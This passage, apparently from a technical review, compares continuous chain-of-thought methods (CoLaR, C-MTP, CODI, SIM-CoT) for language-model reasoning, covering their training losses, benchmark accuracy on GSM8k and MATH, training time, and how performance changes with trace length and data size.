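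The scaling made a difference in the CoLaR experiments, but Yerram and colleagues found no difference between the versions with and without it. CoLaR's random factor may explain this. With plain averaging, the typical size of a latent depends on the factor, so a CoLaR model has to handle five different scales. Yerram and colleagues train a separate model for each factor, so each model handles only one scale.

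### CoLaR's two outputs

CoLaR trains the model to make two predictions at each latent position. One comes from the language head, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities. Ideally, the head would predict all s tokens in the next group, but it produces only one distribution, so Tan and colleagues pick one token at random from each group as the label. Over many training steps, every token in the group is used as the label, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all of them. At inference, the language head's predictions determine when reasoning stops, and the head then generates the answer.

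The other prediction comes from a latent head, a small network that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the next latent. At inference, CoLaR forms the latent by adding random noise to the mean:

z = μ + σε

Here ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. This noise lets the model make different attempts at the same problem, and a later reinforcement learning stage uses those attempts.

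Tan and colleagues tried two losses for the latent head. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the correct latent is under the predicted distribution. For each number in the vector, leaving out a constant, it is:

L_NLL = (z − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

This is the standard form. The formula printed in the paper has σ in place of σ² in the denominator, so anyone reimplementing CoLaR should check the code. The alternative, which they call soft-MSE, combines the expected squared error with a reward for variety:

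L_soft = E_ε[(μ + σε − z)²] − α × ½ log(2πeσ²)

The last factor is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and α sets the entropy's weight.

Under NLL, the best σ² equals the average squared error, so the model adds more noise where it is less certain. A larger σ also weakens the gradient on the mean, because the loss divides the squared error by σ². Under soft-MSE, the expected squared error is (μ − z)² + σ², so the best σ² is α/2 at every position, however hard the prediction is. The model therefore fits the mean by ordinary squared error and adds a fixed amount of noise.

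The table shows GSM8k accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on structured traces, where CoT-SFT scored 49.4%. CoLaR used an average of 12.7 latents at factor 2 and 5.6 at factor 5.

| Version of CoLaR | Factor 2 (%) | Factor 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, with soft-MSE | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Latent head predicts a single vector, with no noise | 39.7 | 26.7 |
| No trace tokens as labels for the language head | 39.1 | 24.8 |
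| Plain average in place of the scaled sum | 36.9 | 20.6 |
| NLL in place of soft-MSE | 32.3 | 20.3 |

Changing the loss had the largest effect. Tan and colleagues say that NLL makes the latents too random for simple problems, though they use it for harder mathematics, where they want more exploration. The noise itself barely helped at this stage. They also call dense supervision from the trace tokens crucial, but removing those labels lowered the score by at most two points. The latent head in that version still had a target at every position, so the result does not show how CoLaR would perform without dense supervision. Each score comes from five test runs that differ only in their random sampling, and training used one fixed seed, so differences of about a point mean little.

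CoLaR lost less accuracy with a larger model. In a separate test with written solutions of about 93 tokens, CoLaR with a compression factor of 2 scored 40.4% on GSM8k with the 1B model, compared with 47.5% for explicit CoT. With Llama 8B, it scored 70.8%, compared with 76.5%. CoLaR therefore kept 85% of explicit CoT's accuracy with the 1B model and 93% with the 8B model.

### C-MTP predicts tokens instead of a vector

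A latent head like CoLaR's predicts poorly when a solution can continue in more than one way. Suppose the correct next latent is (2, 0) in half of the training traces and (0, 2) in the other half. The squared error is lowest for a mean of (1, 1), which matches neither. Adding a standard deviation cannot solve this, because a normal distribution has only one peak. The language head can represent both options, but CoLaR does not use that head's output to build the next latent.

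Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) provide some wider evidence against using vectors as targets. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, they compared pulling a latent towards an encoding of a reasoning step with training a decoder to recover the step's text from the latent. They argue that a rigid vector target can collapse the space of latents and reduce the information it holds, while decoding leaves the model more freedom. Their analysis starts from GPT-2 and Coconut's training stages, so it is only indirect evidence about CoLaR.

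In C-MTP, Yerram and colleagues keep the merged embeddings as inputs but train the model to predict the tokens inside them. The name refers to multi-token prediction, an existing technique in which a model predicts several upcoming tokens at once. They choose a factor s before training and divide the trace into spans of s tokens. Each latent is the average of its tokens' embeddings:

z_i = (1/s) × (E(t_{i,1}) + … + E(t_{i,s}))

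Here t_{i,j} is the j-th token of span i. The loss covers every token in every span:

L_multi = −Σ_i Σ_j log P_j(t_{i,j} | E(Q), z_1, …, z_{i−1})

P_j is the distribution for the j-th position in the span. The last term in the basic objective is the usual loss on the answer, given the question and all the latents. Yerram and colleagues also add CODI's distillation loss.

An ordinary language model produces one distribution per position, but C-MTP must produce s. A two-layer network takes the hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, and outputs s × d numbers, which the model splits into s vectors of length d. For Llama-3.2-1B at factor 4, the network turns 2,048 numbers into 8,192, giving four vectors. Each vector then goes through the model's usual output matrix to give a probability for every token in the vocabulary. All s distributions come from the same hidden state in the same pass.

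At inference, C-MTP repeats the following loop:

1. Run the model over the question and the latents so far, and take the final hidden state.
2. Turn it into s distributions and sample one token from each.
3. Average the embeddings of those tokens and append the result as the next latent.
4. If one of the sampled tokens marks the end of the reasoning, leave the loop and write the answer as ordinary text. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

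The model therefore determines how many latents it uses. When trained on structured traces at factor 2, it used about 6 latents per problem on MultiArith, which is easy, and 14 on GSM-Hard.

### What C-MTP needs in training

Yerram and colleagues tested C-MTP with and without the distillation loss, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and structured traces. Scores are averages over five runs.

| Factor | Latents on GSM8k | GSM8k, with distillation (%) | GSM8k, without (%) | SVAMP, with (%) | SVAMP, without (%) |
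|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.1 | 53.30 | 52.12 | 62.10 | 59.50 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 46.50 | 46.00 | 56.08 | 56.10 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 40.70 | 36.60 | 50.98 | 48.70 |

Removing distillation from C-MTP lowered its GSM8k accuracy only slightly at factors 2 and 3, but by about four points at factor 4. CODI depends far more on its teacher, and its accuracy on GPT-2 fell by nearly half without the distillation loss. C-MTP can train without a teacher because it already has a target for every token of the trace.

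C-MTP still depends on earlier training in written reasoning, which all the models in the table had received. Yerram and colleagues also tried a multitask version that, like CODI, learns to write traces and reason in latents at the same time. At factor 3, this version scored 48.29% on GSM8k, compared with 46.50% for the standard version, but it scored about a point lower on SVAMP and MultiArith. They prefer the standard version because it does better on unfamiliar problems, though the difference is small and the multitask version does better on GSM-Hard. Neither version's results show how C-MTP would do with a model that had never learned to write its reasoning.

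The comparison with CoLaR favours predicting tokens. When Yerram and colleagues trained both on the same data, CoLaR scored 41.23% on GSM8k at factor 2, 12 points below C-MTP. C-MTP at factor 4 did about as well as CoLaR at factor 2, with fewer than half as many latents, and it needed about 5 epochs where CoLaR needed about 50. Distillation does not explain the gap, since C-MTP scored 52.12% without it. CoLaR's random factor does not look responsible either, because Tan and colleagues found that it helped. The remaining difference is mainly in what the model has to predict, and language models already predict tokens in pretraining.

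### A worked example

The shortcut to Bella's problem gives the short trace "18 − 6 = 12", followed by a marker for the end of the reasoning. Counting each number, each symbol and the marker as one token gives six tokens, or three spans at factor 2. The embeddings here are invented and have two numbers each, which is enough to show the calculation.

| Span | Embeddings | C-MTP: average | CoLaR: sum divided by √2 |
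|---|---|---|---|
| 18, − | (4, 2) and (0, −2) | (2, 0) | (2.83, 0) |
| 6, = | (2, 2) and (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 12, end | (3, 1) and (−1, −3) | (1, −1) | (1.41, −1.41) |

For C-MTP, the training sequence is the question, the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the answer. In a single pass, the model predicts "18" and "−" from the question alone, "6" and "=" from the question and (2, 0), and "12" and the end marker from the question, (2, 0) and (0, 1). It predicts the answer, 12, from the question and all three vectors.

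Suppose the model gives "18" a probability of 0.8 in the first position and "−" a probability of 0.5 in the second. The first span then adds −log 0.8 − log 0.5, or about 0.92, to the loss. CoLaR would instead compare its predicted mean and standard deviation with (2.83, 0) and train the language head on "18" or "−", chosen at random.

Averaging loses the order of the tokens in a span. In the example, reversing the first span to "− 18" leaves the average at (2, 0), even though the span now means subtracting 18 from something rather than subtracting something from 18. The context makes the order clear at the start of a trace, because there is nothing yet to subtract 18 from, but it may not in the middle of a longer calculation. If the software splits numbers into single digits, 12 and 21 also share an average, and Yerram and colleagues suggest that a mix-up of this kind led one of their models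 to calculate 21 / 12 as 1. C-MTP predicts the tokens in order, with a separate distribution for each position, but loses that order when it averages them. CoLaR's scaled sum also loses the order. Either method is much less likely to lose which tokens a span contains, because pairs containing different tokens will rarely have the same average in 2,048 dimensions.

Sampling causes a separate problem. Suppose half the training solutions to problems like this one begin with "18 − 6" and the other half begin with "12 × 18". The model should give a probability of 0.5 each to "18" and "12" in the first place, and to "−" and "×" in the second. C-MTP samples the two places independently, so each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time. "18 ×" is a workable start here, but "12 −" belongs to neither solution, and the model has to continue from its average, (1.5, −0.5). A written trace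 would avoid this because the model would condition the second token on "12".

Both problems have known remedies at a compression factor of 2. *SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg et al., 2026) merges each pair of tokens with a learned network that preserves their order, and predicts the second token only after the first.

### Latents that can be read back

C-MTP builds every latent from sampled tokens, so saving those tokens gives a readable record of the reasoning. In one example from Yerram and colleagues, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest. The model's spans begin "Janet", "has", "16 −", "3 =", "13 eggs". A few spans later the model multiplies 13 by 4 instead of subtracting, and a reader can see exactly where the solution goes wrong.

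CODI's latents leave no such record, and Yerram and colleagues describe its reasoning as uninterpretable. Shen and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens nearest to the latents, but this recovers only part of the content. SIM-CoT needs its decoder to turn latents into text.

CoLaR falls between these cases. Its latents are predictions of scaled sums, with noise added, so they need not match any actual combination of tokens, but they can still be compared with the vocabulary embeddings. In a problem about the price of spoons, Tan and colleagues looked up the tokens closest to seven latents at factor 2 and recovered both equations, 21 / 7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15. At factor 5, the tokens closest to the three latents were mostly the informative ones, without the symbols that mark the start of an equation. This single example doesn't show how often such a reading would be correct.

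Making the latents readable limits the information they can carry. The tokens in a span determine its latent, so a C-MTP latent at factor 2 can carry no more information than two tokens, which is less than 32 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000. Nor can it keep several possible next steps open, as Hao and colleagues hoped Coconut's latents could, because sampling has already chosen one token for each position. C-MTP therefore serves the first aim of continuous CoT, fewer sequential steps, but largely gives up the second, richer steps.

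### The number of latents grows with the trace

All three methods tie the number of latents to the length of the trace, whereas CODI's budget stays fixed. In C-MTP, a trace of L tokens becomes L / s latents, rounded up, and a wordier style of solution makes the reasoning longer even if the arithmetic stays the same. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Yerram and colleagues report these average lengths at inference:

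| Style of trace | Tokens written by CoT-SFT | C-MTP latents, factor 2 | C-MTP latents, factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 27 | 12 | 6 |
| Semi-natural | 70 | 34 | 17 |
| Realistic | 350 | 164 | not tested |

C-MTP also has to predict filler, because every token of the trace is a target. A phrase such as "we can follow these steps" takes up as many latents as an equation of the same length, and the loss doesn't reward the model for leaving it out. The only way to shorten the reasoning is to raise the compression factor. Fitting a 350-token trace into ten latents would take a factor of 35, and on structured traces C-MTP already lost 12.6 points on GSM8k when the factor rose from 2 to 4.

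## Comparing the two approaches on short traces

Yerram and colleagues compared direct and indirect supervision on the structured traces of GSM8k-Aug. They kept 1% of its roughly 385,000 problems for validation and trained on the rest. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They used the official code for CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR.

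The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs that differed by less than one point. The number after C-MTP or CoLaR is the compression factor. The Coconut scores come from Shen and colleagues' CODI paper.

| Method | Steps on GSM8k | GSM8k | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-SFT | 27.2 | 61.94 | 14.22 | 64.96 | 98.89 |
| Coconut | 6 | 45.30 | 9.90 | 48.80 | 90.10 |
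| CODI | 6 | 53.03 | 12.40 | 60.26 | 99.11 |
| SIM-CoT | 6 | 53.95 | 12.45 | 58.62 | 97.78 |
| CoLaR-2 | 13.0 | 41.23 | 8.87 | 52.46 | 90.56 |
| C-MTP-2 | 12.1 | 53.30 | 12.59 | 62.10 | 95.33 |
| C-MTP-4 | 5.8 | 40.70 | 9.29 | 50.98 | 94.67 |

On GSM8k, CODI, SIM-CoT and C-MTP-2 score within a point of one another, a difference too small for the test to distinguish, but C-MTP-2 needs twice as many latents to reach that score. At factor 4, C-MTP uses about as many latents as CODI and scores 12 points lower. This disadvantage disappears on easier problems because C-MTP stops when it has finished. On SVAMP, C-MTP-2 averages only 5.1 latents and still scores slightly higher than CODI with six.

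The table has no score for a model that answers directly, but *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports 33.0% for one trained from the same starting model on the same dataset. The paper's explicit CoT model scored 60.2%, so the two sets of experiments are probably close enough to combine. Relative to the 33.0% baseline, CODI, SIM-CoT and C-MTP-2 achieve about 70% of the gain from explicit CoT. C-MTP-4 and CoLaR-2 achieve less than 30% of that gain, even though their retained accuracies are about 66%.

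### The ranking changes with the model

Yerram and colleagues conclude that on Llama, indirect supervision does better on problems like the training data and direct supervision does better on unfamiliar ones. The scores support this only loosely. SIM-CoT leads C-MTP-2 by 0.65 points on GSM8k, and CODI is ahead by almost four points on MultiArith, which is one of the unfamiliar sets. The differences are larger on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and there Yerram and colleagues found the opposite pattern:

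| Method | Steps on GSM8k | GSM8k | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-SFT | 36.5 | 68.23 | 26.23 | 68.36 | 98.00 |
| CODI | 6 | 44.50 | 10.46 | 63.10 | 92.22 |
| CoLaR-2 | 17.9 | 37.48 | 9.01 | 49.90 | 84.33 |
| C-MTP-2 | 16.6 | 50.57 | 11.78 | 54.20 | 90.44 |
| C-MTP-4 | 8.0 | 34.42 | 8.02 | 44.24 | 72.11 |

C-MTP-2 now leads CODI by six points on GSM8k, while CODI leads by nine on SVAMP. Yerram and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are broadly comparable and that the better choice depends on the model. It is hard to conclude more from only two models. Their list of training settings also omits CODI on Qwen with structured traces, so readers cannot tell how carefully they tuned that run.

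Qwen is better than Llama at written reasoning, but the latent methods do not carry this advantage over. Every latent method in both tables scores lower on GSM8k with Qwen than with Llama. CODI's retained accuracy falls from 86% with Llama to 65% with Qwen, and C-MTP-2's falls from 86% to 74%. On GSM-Hard, CoT-SFT scores nearly twice as high with Qwen as with Llama, while the latent methods stay at about 12% or below.

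### Why CoLaR once looked much better

Tan and colleagues introduced CoLaR with results that put it far ahead of earlier latent methods. They used the same model and dataset, but their GSM8k scores look very different from those of Yerram and colleagues:

| Method | Tan and colleagues | Yerram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-SFT | 49.4 | 61.94 |
| CoLaR-2 | 40.1 | 41.23 |
| Coconut | 23.1 | 45.30 |
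| CODI | 13.3 | 53.03 |

CoLaR does about as well in both studies, so the difference comes from the other methods. Tan and colleagues wrote their own version of CODI because its code was not available, while Yerram and colleagues used the official code and got results close to the published ones. In an appendix, they attribute the discrepancy to differences in implementation. The learning rate may be part of it. Tan and colleagues used 0.0001 in all their fine-tuning, an eighth of the rate that CODI's developers chose for a Llama model of this size. Whatever the cause, their version of CODI clearly failed, since its score of 13.3% is 20 points below what the same model can score with no reasoning.

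The appendix does not discuss the 12-point gap in CoT-SFT. Other groups have reported 58% to 62% for Llama 1B on this dataset, so the lower figure is the unusual one. Tan and colleagues sampled their models' answers at a temperature of 1, which adds randomness to every token and may have reduced the accuracy of the written traces.

How well CoLaR compares depends heavily on the baseline. It retains 81% of the weaker CoT-SFT baseline's accuracy and 67% of the stronger one's. Tan and colleagues reported that CoLaR at factor 5 was 14.1 points more accurate than Coconut, averaged over four test sets. But with Coconut's scores from the CODI paper, CoLaR-2 and Coconut average almost the same accuracy (48.3% and 48.5%), and CoLaR-2 takes about twice as many steps on GSM8k.

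### Training time

Yerram and colleagues timed one training step, forward and backward, on an Nvidia H200 processor. They compared CODI using six latents to C-MTP at factor 4, since these settings compress the traces by similar amounts.

| Model | Batch size | CODI (ms) | C-MTP (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 822 | 343 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32 | 1,019 | 630 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 | 1,126 | 306 | 3.7 |
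| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 1,219 | 552 | 2.2 |

Most of CODI's six sequential passes are very short, so they need not take six times as long as a single pass. The Llama sequences in this test had 128 tokens, about 77 for the question, 38 for the trace and 13 for the answer. With a key-value cache, CODI processes the question once, adds one position for each latent, and covers the answer in one longer pass at the end, for a total of about 96 positions. C-MTP turns the 38 trace tokens into 10 latents and processes about 100 positions in one pass. Excluding the teacher, the two methods therefore do a similar amount of arithmetic.

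CODI still takes longer because, for each short pass, the processor has to fetch the model's weights and the cached vectors from memory to compute only one position per example. A larger batch gives it more to compute per pass. Doubling the batch on Llama raised CODI's time per step by 24% and C-MTP's by 84%, so the gap narrowed. Yerram and colleagues describe a factor of two as a lower bound on the gap, but they measured 1.6 for Llama at a batch size of 32. Their main CODI run on Llama used batches of 64, where the gap is probably smaller still.

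CODI was trained for eight epochs on these traces and C-MTP for five. At the speeds measured with a batch size of 32, this would take roughly 27 hours for CODI and 10 for C-MTP on one H200. These estimates exclude the initial fine-tuning on written traces that both methods need.

### Smaller training sets

C-MTP also learns more from a small dataset. Yerram and colleagues trained models with both methods on random subsets of 12,000 to 200,000 problems, trying several learning rates and numbers of epochs on each. They used the multitask version of C-MTP to match CODI. C-MTP did better on subsets of up to about 100,000 problems, and its lead was largest at 12,000. The lead was clearest on GSM8k and GSM-Hard, and smaller and less consistent on SVAMP and MultiArith.

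This is likely because C-MTP has a target for every token of a trace. With the full dataset, CODI instead scores about five points higher on GSM8k than the multitask version of C-MTP at factor 3.

Yerram and colleagues also compared the methods at about the same training time, which let C-MTP-4 train on twice as many problems as CODI. On GSM8k, C-MTP-4 scored 29.19% with 100,000 problems, and CODI scored 20.85% with 50,000. With 175,000 problems, C-MTP-4 reached 33.59%, compared with 26.00% for CODI with 88,000. On MultiArith, C-MTP-4 led by at least 40 points at all four training budgets. CODI was slightly ahead on SVAMP at one budget, although Yerram and colleagues describe C-MTP-4 as consistently better.

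These scores are low. The best is about what Chen and colleagues' model scored on the full dataset without any reasoning. In this test, C-MTP learned faster early on, but CODI overtook C-MTP-4 once it had enough data and time.

### Problems with unfamiliar structures

GSM8k-Aug is large, but many of its problems have the same structure. To measure this, Yerram and colleagues replaced the numbers in each trace with letters. In one problem, the task is to find the total cost of buying two shoes each for 12 basketball players at $75 a shoe. Its trace, 12 × 2 = 24 and 24 × 75 = 1800, becomes the template a × b = r0 and r0 × c = r1. Nearly 15,000 training problems reduce to this template, and more than 24,000 reduce to a single division. The 10 most common templates cover 28% of the dataset, the top 100 cover 53%, and about the top 3,000 cover 80%.

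A model trained on this data could therefore do well by recognizing a template from the wording of a question and filling in the numbers. The problems imitate GSM8k, so its test set probably contains many of the same templates, and a good score there does not show that the model can combine steps in a new order.

To test this, Yerram and colleagues grouped the problems by whether they had two, three or four steps, then split each group into halves, A and B, so that no template appeared in both. They trained on one half and tested on unseen problems from both halves. CODI used four, six or eight latents, to match the lengths that C-MTP-4 produced. The columns headed A to B and B to A show accuracy on templates absent from the training half.

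| Steps | Method | A to A | A to B | B to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C-MTP-4 | 73.41 | 53.54 | 72.42 | 60.40 |
| 2 | CODI | 75.11 | 51.56 | 76.52 | 63.79 |
| 3 | C-MTP-4 | 56.46 | 42.86 | 55.38 | 46.09 |
| 3 | CODI | 41.88 | 27.10 | 40.41 | 26.42 |
| 4 | C-MTP-4 | 32.55 | 24.04 | 33.40 | 24.68 |
| 4 | CODI | 17.87 | 13.83 | 18.51 | 17.23 |

Both methods lose accuracy on new templates in every case, so the usual GSM8k score overstates their ability. C-MTP-4 is well ahead of CODI on new templates at three steps (42.86% against 27.10% in one direction) and at four (24.04% against 13.83%). At two steps, each method is more accurate in one direction, although Yerram and colleagues write that C-MTP generalizes better in all settings.

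They attribute CODI's lower scores to overfitting, meaning that its sequential training ties it too closely to the templates it has seen. The three-step results fit this explanation. Averaged over both directions, CODI keeps 65% of its accuracy when the templates are new, compared with 80% for C-MTP-4. But at four steps CODI keeps 85%, compared with 74% for C-MTP-4. CODI's main problem with longer solutions is that it does badly even on templates from its training half.

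The amount of data may explain much of this. The six halves contain at most the 385,000 problems in the dataset, so they average at most about 64,000 each. C-MTP leads at that size even when the templates are familiar. A cleaner test would hold out some templates and train both methods on several hundred thousand problems.

### Which training signals help

Chen and colleagues examined the training signals separately instead of comparing finished methods. They trained GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug and added or removed one signal at a time:

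| Training signal | GSM8k (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only, no latents | 18.7 |
| Answer only, six latents | 18.3 |
| Answer only, six latents, with a decoder for each step | 18.2 |
| Answer only, latents added in stages | 18.7 |
| Coconut's stages, without resetting the optimizer | 24.7 |
| Coconut's stages | 31.2 |
| Coconut's stages, each latent matched to the average embedding of its step | 23.2 |
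| Coconut's stages, with a decoder, one latent per step | 34.9 |
| Coconut's stages, with a decoder, two latents per step | 39.1 |
| Explicit CoT | 43.1 |

Latents trained only on the answer did not help, and the result was similar on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 33.8% with latents and 33.0% without. Chen and colleagues traced this to the gradient, which was strong at the first latent and weak at the other five. Adding latents gradually raised accuracy only when the model also had to predict the written steps that remained at each stage.

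The decoder that SIM-CoT adds made a difference only in combination with those stages. Without them, the latents held enough information for the decoder to reconstruct each step, but the model did not use that information to answer, so some other signal has to make the model rely on the latents. This is consistent with the Llama comparison, where SIM-CoT scored only 0.9 points higher than CODI on GSM8k.

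Matching latents to averaged embeddings lowered accuracy by eight points. Part of the problem is the target itself. Chen and colleagues gave a model the correct averages, so it only had to predict the answer, and it still reached only 41.2%. Averaging a whole step, which is often eight tokens or more, evidently loses much of its content. C-MTP, which Chen and colleagues did not test, averages only two to four embeddings at a time, but their result may explain why its accuracy falls so quickly as the factor rises.

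In another test, the trained models were frozen and a new decoder was trained to recover the written steps from each model's latents. In every model, later latents were harder to decode than early ones. Models whose latents were easier to decode were also more accurate, but this is a correlation among a few versions of GPT-2, so it does not prove that readable latents cause better answers.

### Choosing a method for short traces

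In the abstract of their ICML paper, Yerram and colleagues recommend direct supervision for structured traces because it is efficient and generalizes well. That is reasonable advice for anyone with fewer than about 100,000 traces or little time to train. In either case, C-MTP at factor 2 is the better starting point, and its latents can be read back as text.

CODI makes more sense when there are several hundred thousand traces and the model will answer many questions after training. It takes more compute to train, but on Llama it matches C-MTP-2's accuracy with half as many steps per question. SIM-CoT's extra decoder is hard to justify here, because the gain is less than a point on Llama and training is unstable on Qwen.

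The Qwen results are a reason to try both methods on any other model before choosing one. The trial should include SVAMP or another set of unfamiliar problems, because on Qwen C-MTP scored higher on GSM8k, but CODI led by nine points on SVAMP.

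## Testing the methods on longer traces

Continuous CoT would save the most time on the solutions that language models normally write, which run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Yerram and colleagues first tested longer traces by keeping the grade-school problems and using wordier solutions. They then moved to competition mathematics, which changed the problems, the amount of training data and the origin of the traces as well as their length.

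### The same problems with wordier traces

GSM8k-Aug-NL has the same calculations as GSM8k-Aug, but CoT-SFT writes 70 tokens on average instead of 27. The table shows how this affects Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's accuracy on the GSM8k test.

| Method | Structured: steps | Accuracy (%) | Retained (%) | Semi-natural: steps | Accuracy (%) | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-SFT | 27 | 61.94 | 100 | 70 | 53.68 | 100 |
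| CODI | 6 | 53.03 | 86 | 6 | 47.82 | 89 |
| SIM-CoT | 6 | 53.95 | 87 | 6 | 44.35 | 83 |
| C-MTP-2 | 12 | 53.30 | 86 | 34 | 43.49 | 81 |
| C-MTP-3 | 8 | 46.50 | 75 | 23 | 34.04 | 63 |
| CoLaR-2 | 13 | 41.23 | 67 | 36 | 23.46 | 44 |
| CoLaR-4 | 7 | 29.60 | 48 | 18 | 18.06 | 34 |

CODI and C-MTP-2 performed equally well on bare equations. On the wordier traces, CODI scored four points higher with 6 latents than C-MTP-2 did with 34. CODI's retained accuracy rose by three percentage points, which is within the noise of the test. In Shen and colleagues' own runs of CODI on the same model, retained accuracy also rose, from 90% on structured traces to 92% on semi-natural ones.

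Yerram and colleagues conclude that indirect supervision overtakes direct supervision on verbose traces, but only CODI clearly supports this. SIM-CoT, which also uses indirect supervision, fell from 87% to 83% and scored less than a point above C-MTP-2. A safer conclusion is that verbosity hurt the direct methods, especially at high compression, and had little effect on CODI.

The losses look worse against the 33.0% that Chen, Leong and colleagues measured without any reasoning, a baseline that does not depend on the style of the traces. On the wordier traces, CODI still achieves about 70% of written reasoning's gain over this baseline, but C-MTP-2's share falls from 70% to 51%. C-MTP-3 scores only a point above the baseline, and CoLaR-2 scores almost ten points below it, so CoLaR-2 would have done better without its 36 latents.

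Heavy compression also reduced accuracy on easy problems. On MultiArith, where CoT-SFT still solved 96% after training on semi-natural traces, C-MTP-4 dropped from 94.67% to 67.11%. C-MTP-2 lost only four points, and CODI lost fewer.

Yerram and colleagues found no such pattern outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, using explanations written by GPT-4o mini. CoT-SFT generated 79 tokens per question, slightly more than on the semi-natural arithmetic, and scored 74.40%. C-MTP scored between 69% and 71% at every factor from 2 to 5, with no downward trend, and used 18 latents at factor 5. CODI used six latents and scored 77.12%, which was higher than CoT-SFT's score.

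So a trace of 70 or 80 tokens is not in itself too long to compress. But this experiment also lacks a score for direct answers, and CODI's lead over CoT-SFT suggests that the explanations may not have helped much. If Qwen can usually pick the right option without reasoning, CODI could score well even if its latents lost most of the explanation.

### Competition mathematics

The realistic traces are each model's own correct solutions to the MATH training problems. Training on them takes a lot of compute, so Yerram and colleagues tested only one method from each side, C-MTP at factor 2 and CODI with 6, 10 or 20 latents.

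| Training | Llama 1B: steps | Accuracy (%) | Retained (%) | Qwen 1.5B: steps | Accuracy (%) | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 827 | 24.00 | – | 645 | 53.52 | – |
| CoT-SFT | 350 | 23.80 | 100 | 547 | 52.80 | 100 |
| C-MTP-2 | 164 | 7.40 | 31 | 272 | 14.20 | 27 |
| CODI, 6 latents | 6 | 8.52 | 36 | 6 | 12.44 | 24 |
| CODI, 10 latents | 10 | 9.92 | 42 | 10 | 14.52 | 28 |
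| CODI, 20 latents | 20 | 7.92 | 33 | 20 | 12.96 | 25 |

The abstract of the paper puts the loss at "roughly 65%". This is a relative drop, not a number of percentage points, and it describes Llama, whose four latent models lost between 58% and 69% of CoT-SFT's accuracy. Qwen lost more, between 72% and 76%. In absolute terms, Llama lost 14 to 16 points and Qwen 38 to 40. (Anyone checking these figures should know that the paper's text cites its CommonsenseQA table for them by mistake.)

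Qwen is more than twice as accurate as Llama when both write out their reasoning, but its best latent model is less than five points ahead of Llama's. Qwen's advantage in written reasoning also failed to carry over to the latent models on the structured traces, though the failure was much smaller there.

The results in the table don't establish which latent method is better. Yerram and colleagues name only the 5,000-problem MATH test set, but every accuracy in the table fits a test of 500 problems, so they probably used the common 500-problem subset. With 500 problems, a score near 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. CODI did best with ten latents on both models, but it beat the other two budgets by only one to two points, and it beat C-MTP-2 on Qwen by only a third of a point. Differences this small could be noise. The gap between the latent methods and CoT-SFT is far too large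 to be noise.

Using more latents did not close that gap. CODI did no better with 20 latents than with its usual 6. C-MTP-2 used 164 latents per problem on Llama and 272 on Qwen, and its scores were still in the same range.

### What changed along with the length

Yerram and colleagues read the results as evidence that simplified benchmarks overstate how well continuous CoT works. The results do support this, since the methods clearly failed on a realistic task. It is a further step to say that they failed because the traces were long. Several other conditions changed between the experiments on Llama:

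| | Structured | Semi-natural | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written by CoT-SFT | 27 | 70 | 350 |
| Problems | grade-school | the same | competition |
| Who wrote the traces | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the model itself |
| Problems available for training | about 381,000 | about as many | 7,500 |
| Accuracy of CoT-SFT (%) | 61.94 | 53.68 | 23.80 |

The largest difference is in the training data. MATH has 7,500 training problems, and Yerram and colleagues do not say how many traces were left after they removed the wrong solutions. If each model attempted each problem once and succeeded about as often as it did on the test, roughly 1,800 traces remained for Llama and 4,000 for Qwen. Even if every attempt had succeeded, CODI's ten epochs in batches of 128 would have updated the weights fewer than 600 times, compared with nearly 24,000 times in its eight epochs on the structured traces.

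CODI does badly with little data even when the traces are short. After training on 50,000 structured traces, it reached only about a third of the GSM8k accuracy that CoT-SFT reached with the full dataset, a loss as large as the one on MATH. The comparison is rough because CoT-SFT would also score somewhat lower with 50,000 traces, but a shortage of examples could account for much of CODI's poor result on MATH. It is a weaker explanation for C-MTP's result, because C-MTP learned faster from small datasets and still did no better than CODI on MATH.

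The small dataset hardly hurts CoT-SFT, because a model fine-tuned on its own correct solutions has almost nothing new to learn. The original Llama model scored 24.00% before any training and 23.80% after CoT-SFT, which also cut its solutions to less than half their length. Qwen's score also barely changed. The latent models had to learn an unfamiliar way of computing from the same few thousand examples. The comparison still fairly tests whether continuous CoT is useful in this setting, but the results reflect how hard latents are to learn as well as how much information they can hold.

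The problems are also harder, and the filter for correct solutions adds to this by removing from training the problems a model could not solve while leaving similar ones in the test. Difficulty can lower retained accuracy even when traces are short. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's CoT-SFT wrote 57 tokens on average, yet CODI retained only 40% of its accuracy and C-MTP-2 45%. With Llama, however, CODI retained 87%, even though the problems were harder for Llama's CoT-SFT than for Qwen's.

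The main results and appendix also don't include a score for a model that answers MATH problems directly. If Llama could solve 8% of the problems without reasoning, its latents would have contributed almost nothing. If it could solve only 2%, they would have supplied about a third of the benefit of written reasoning. Retained accuracy would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the latents helped.

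### An experiment that would isolate length

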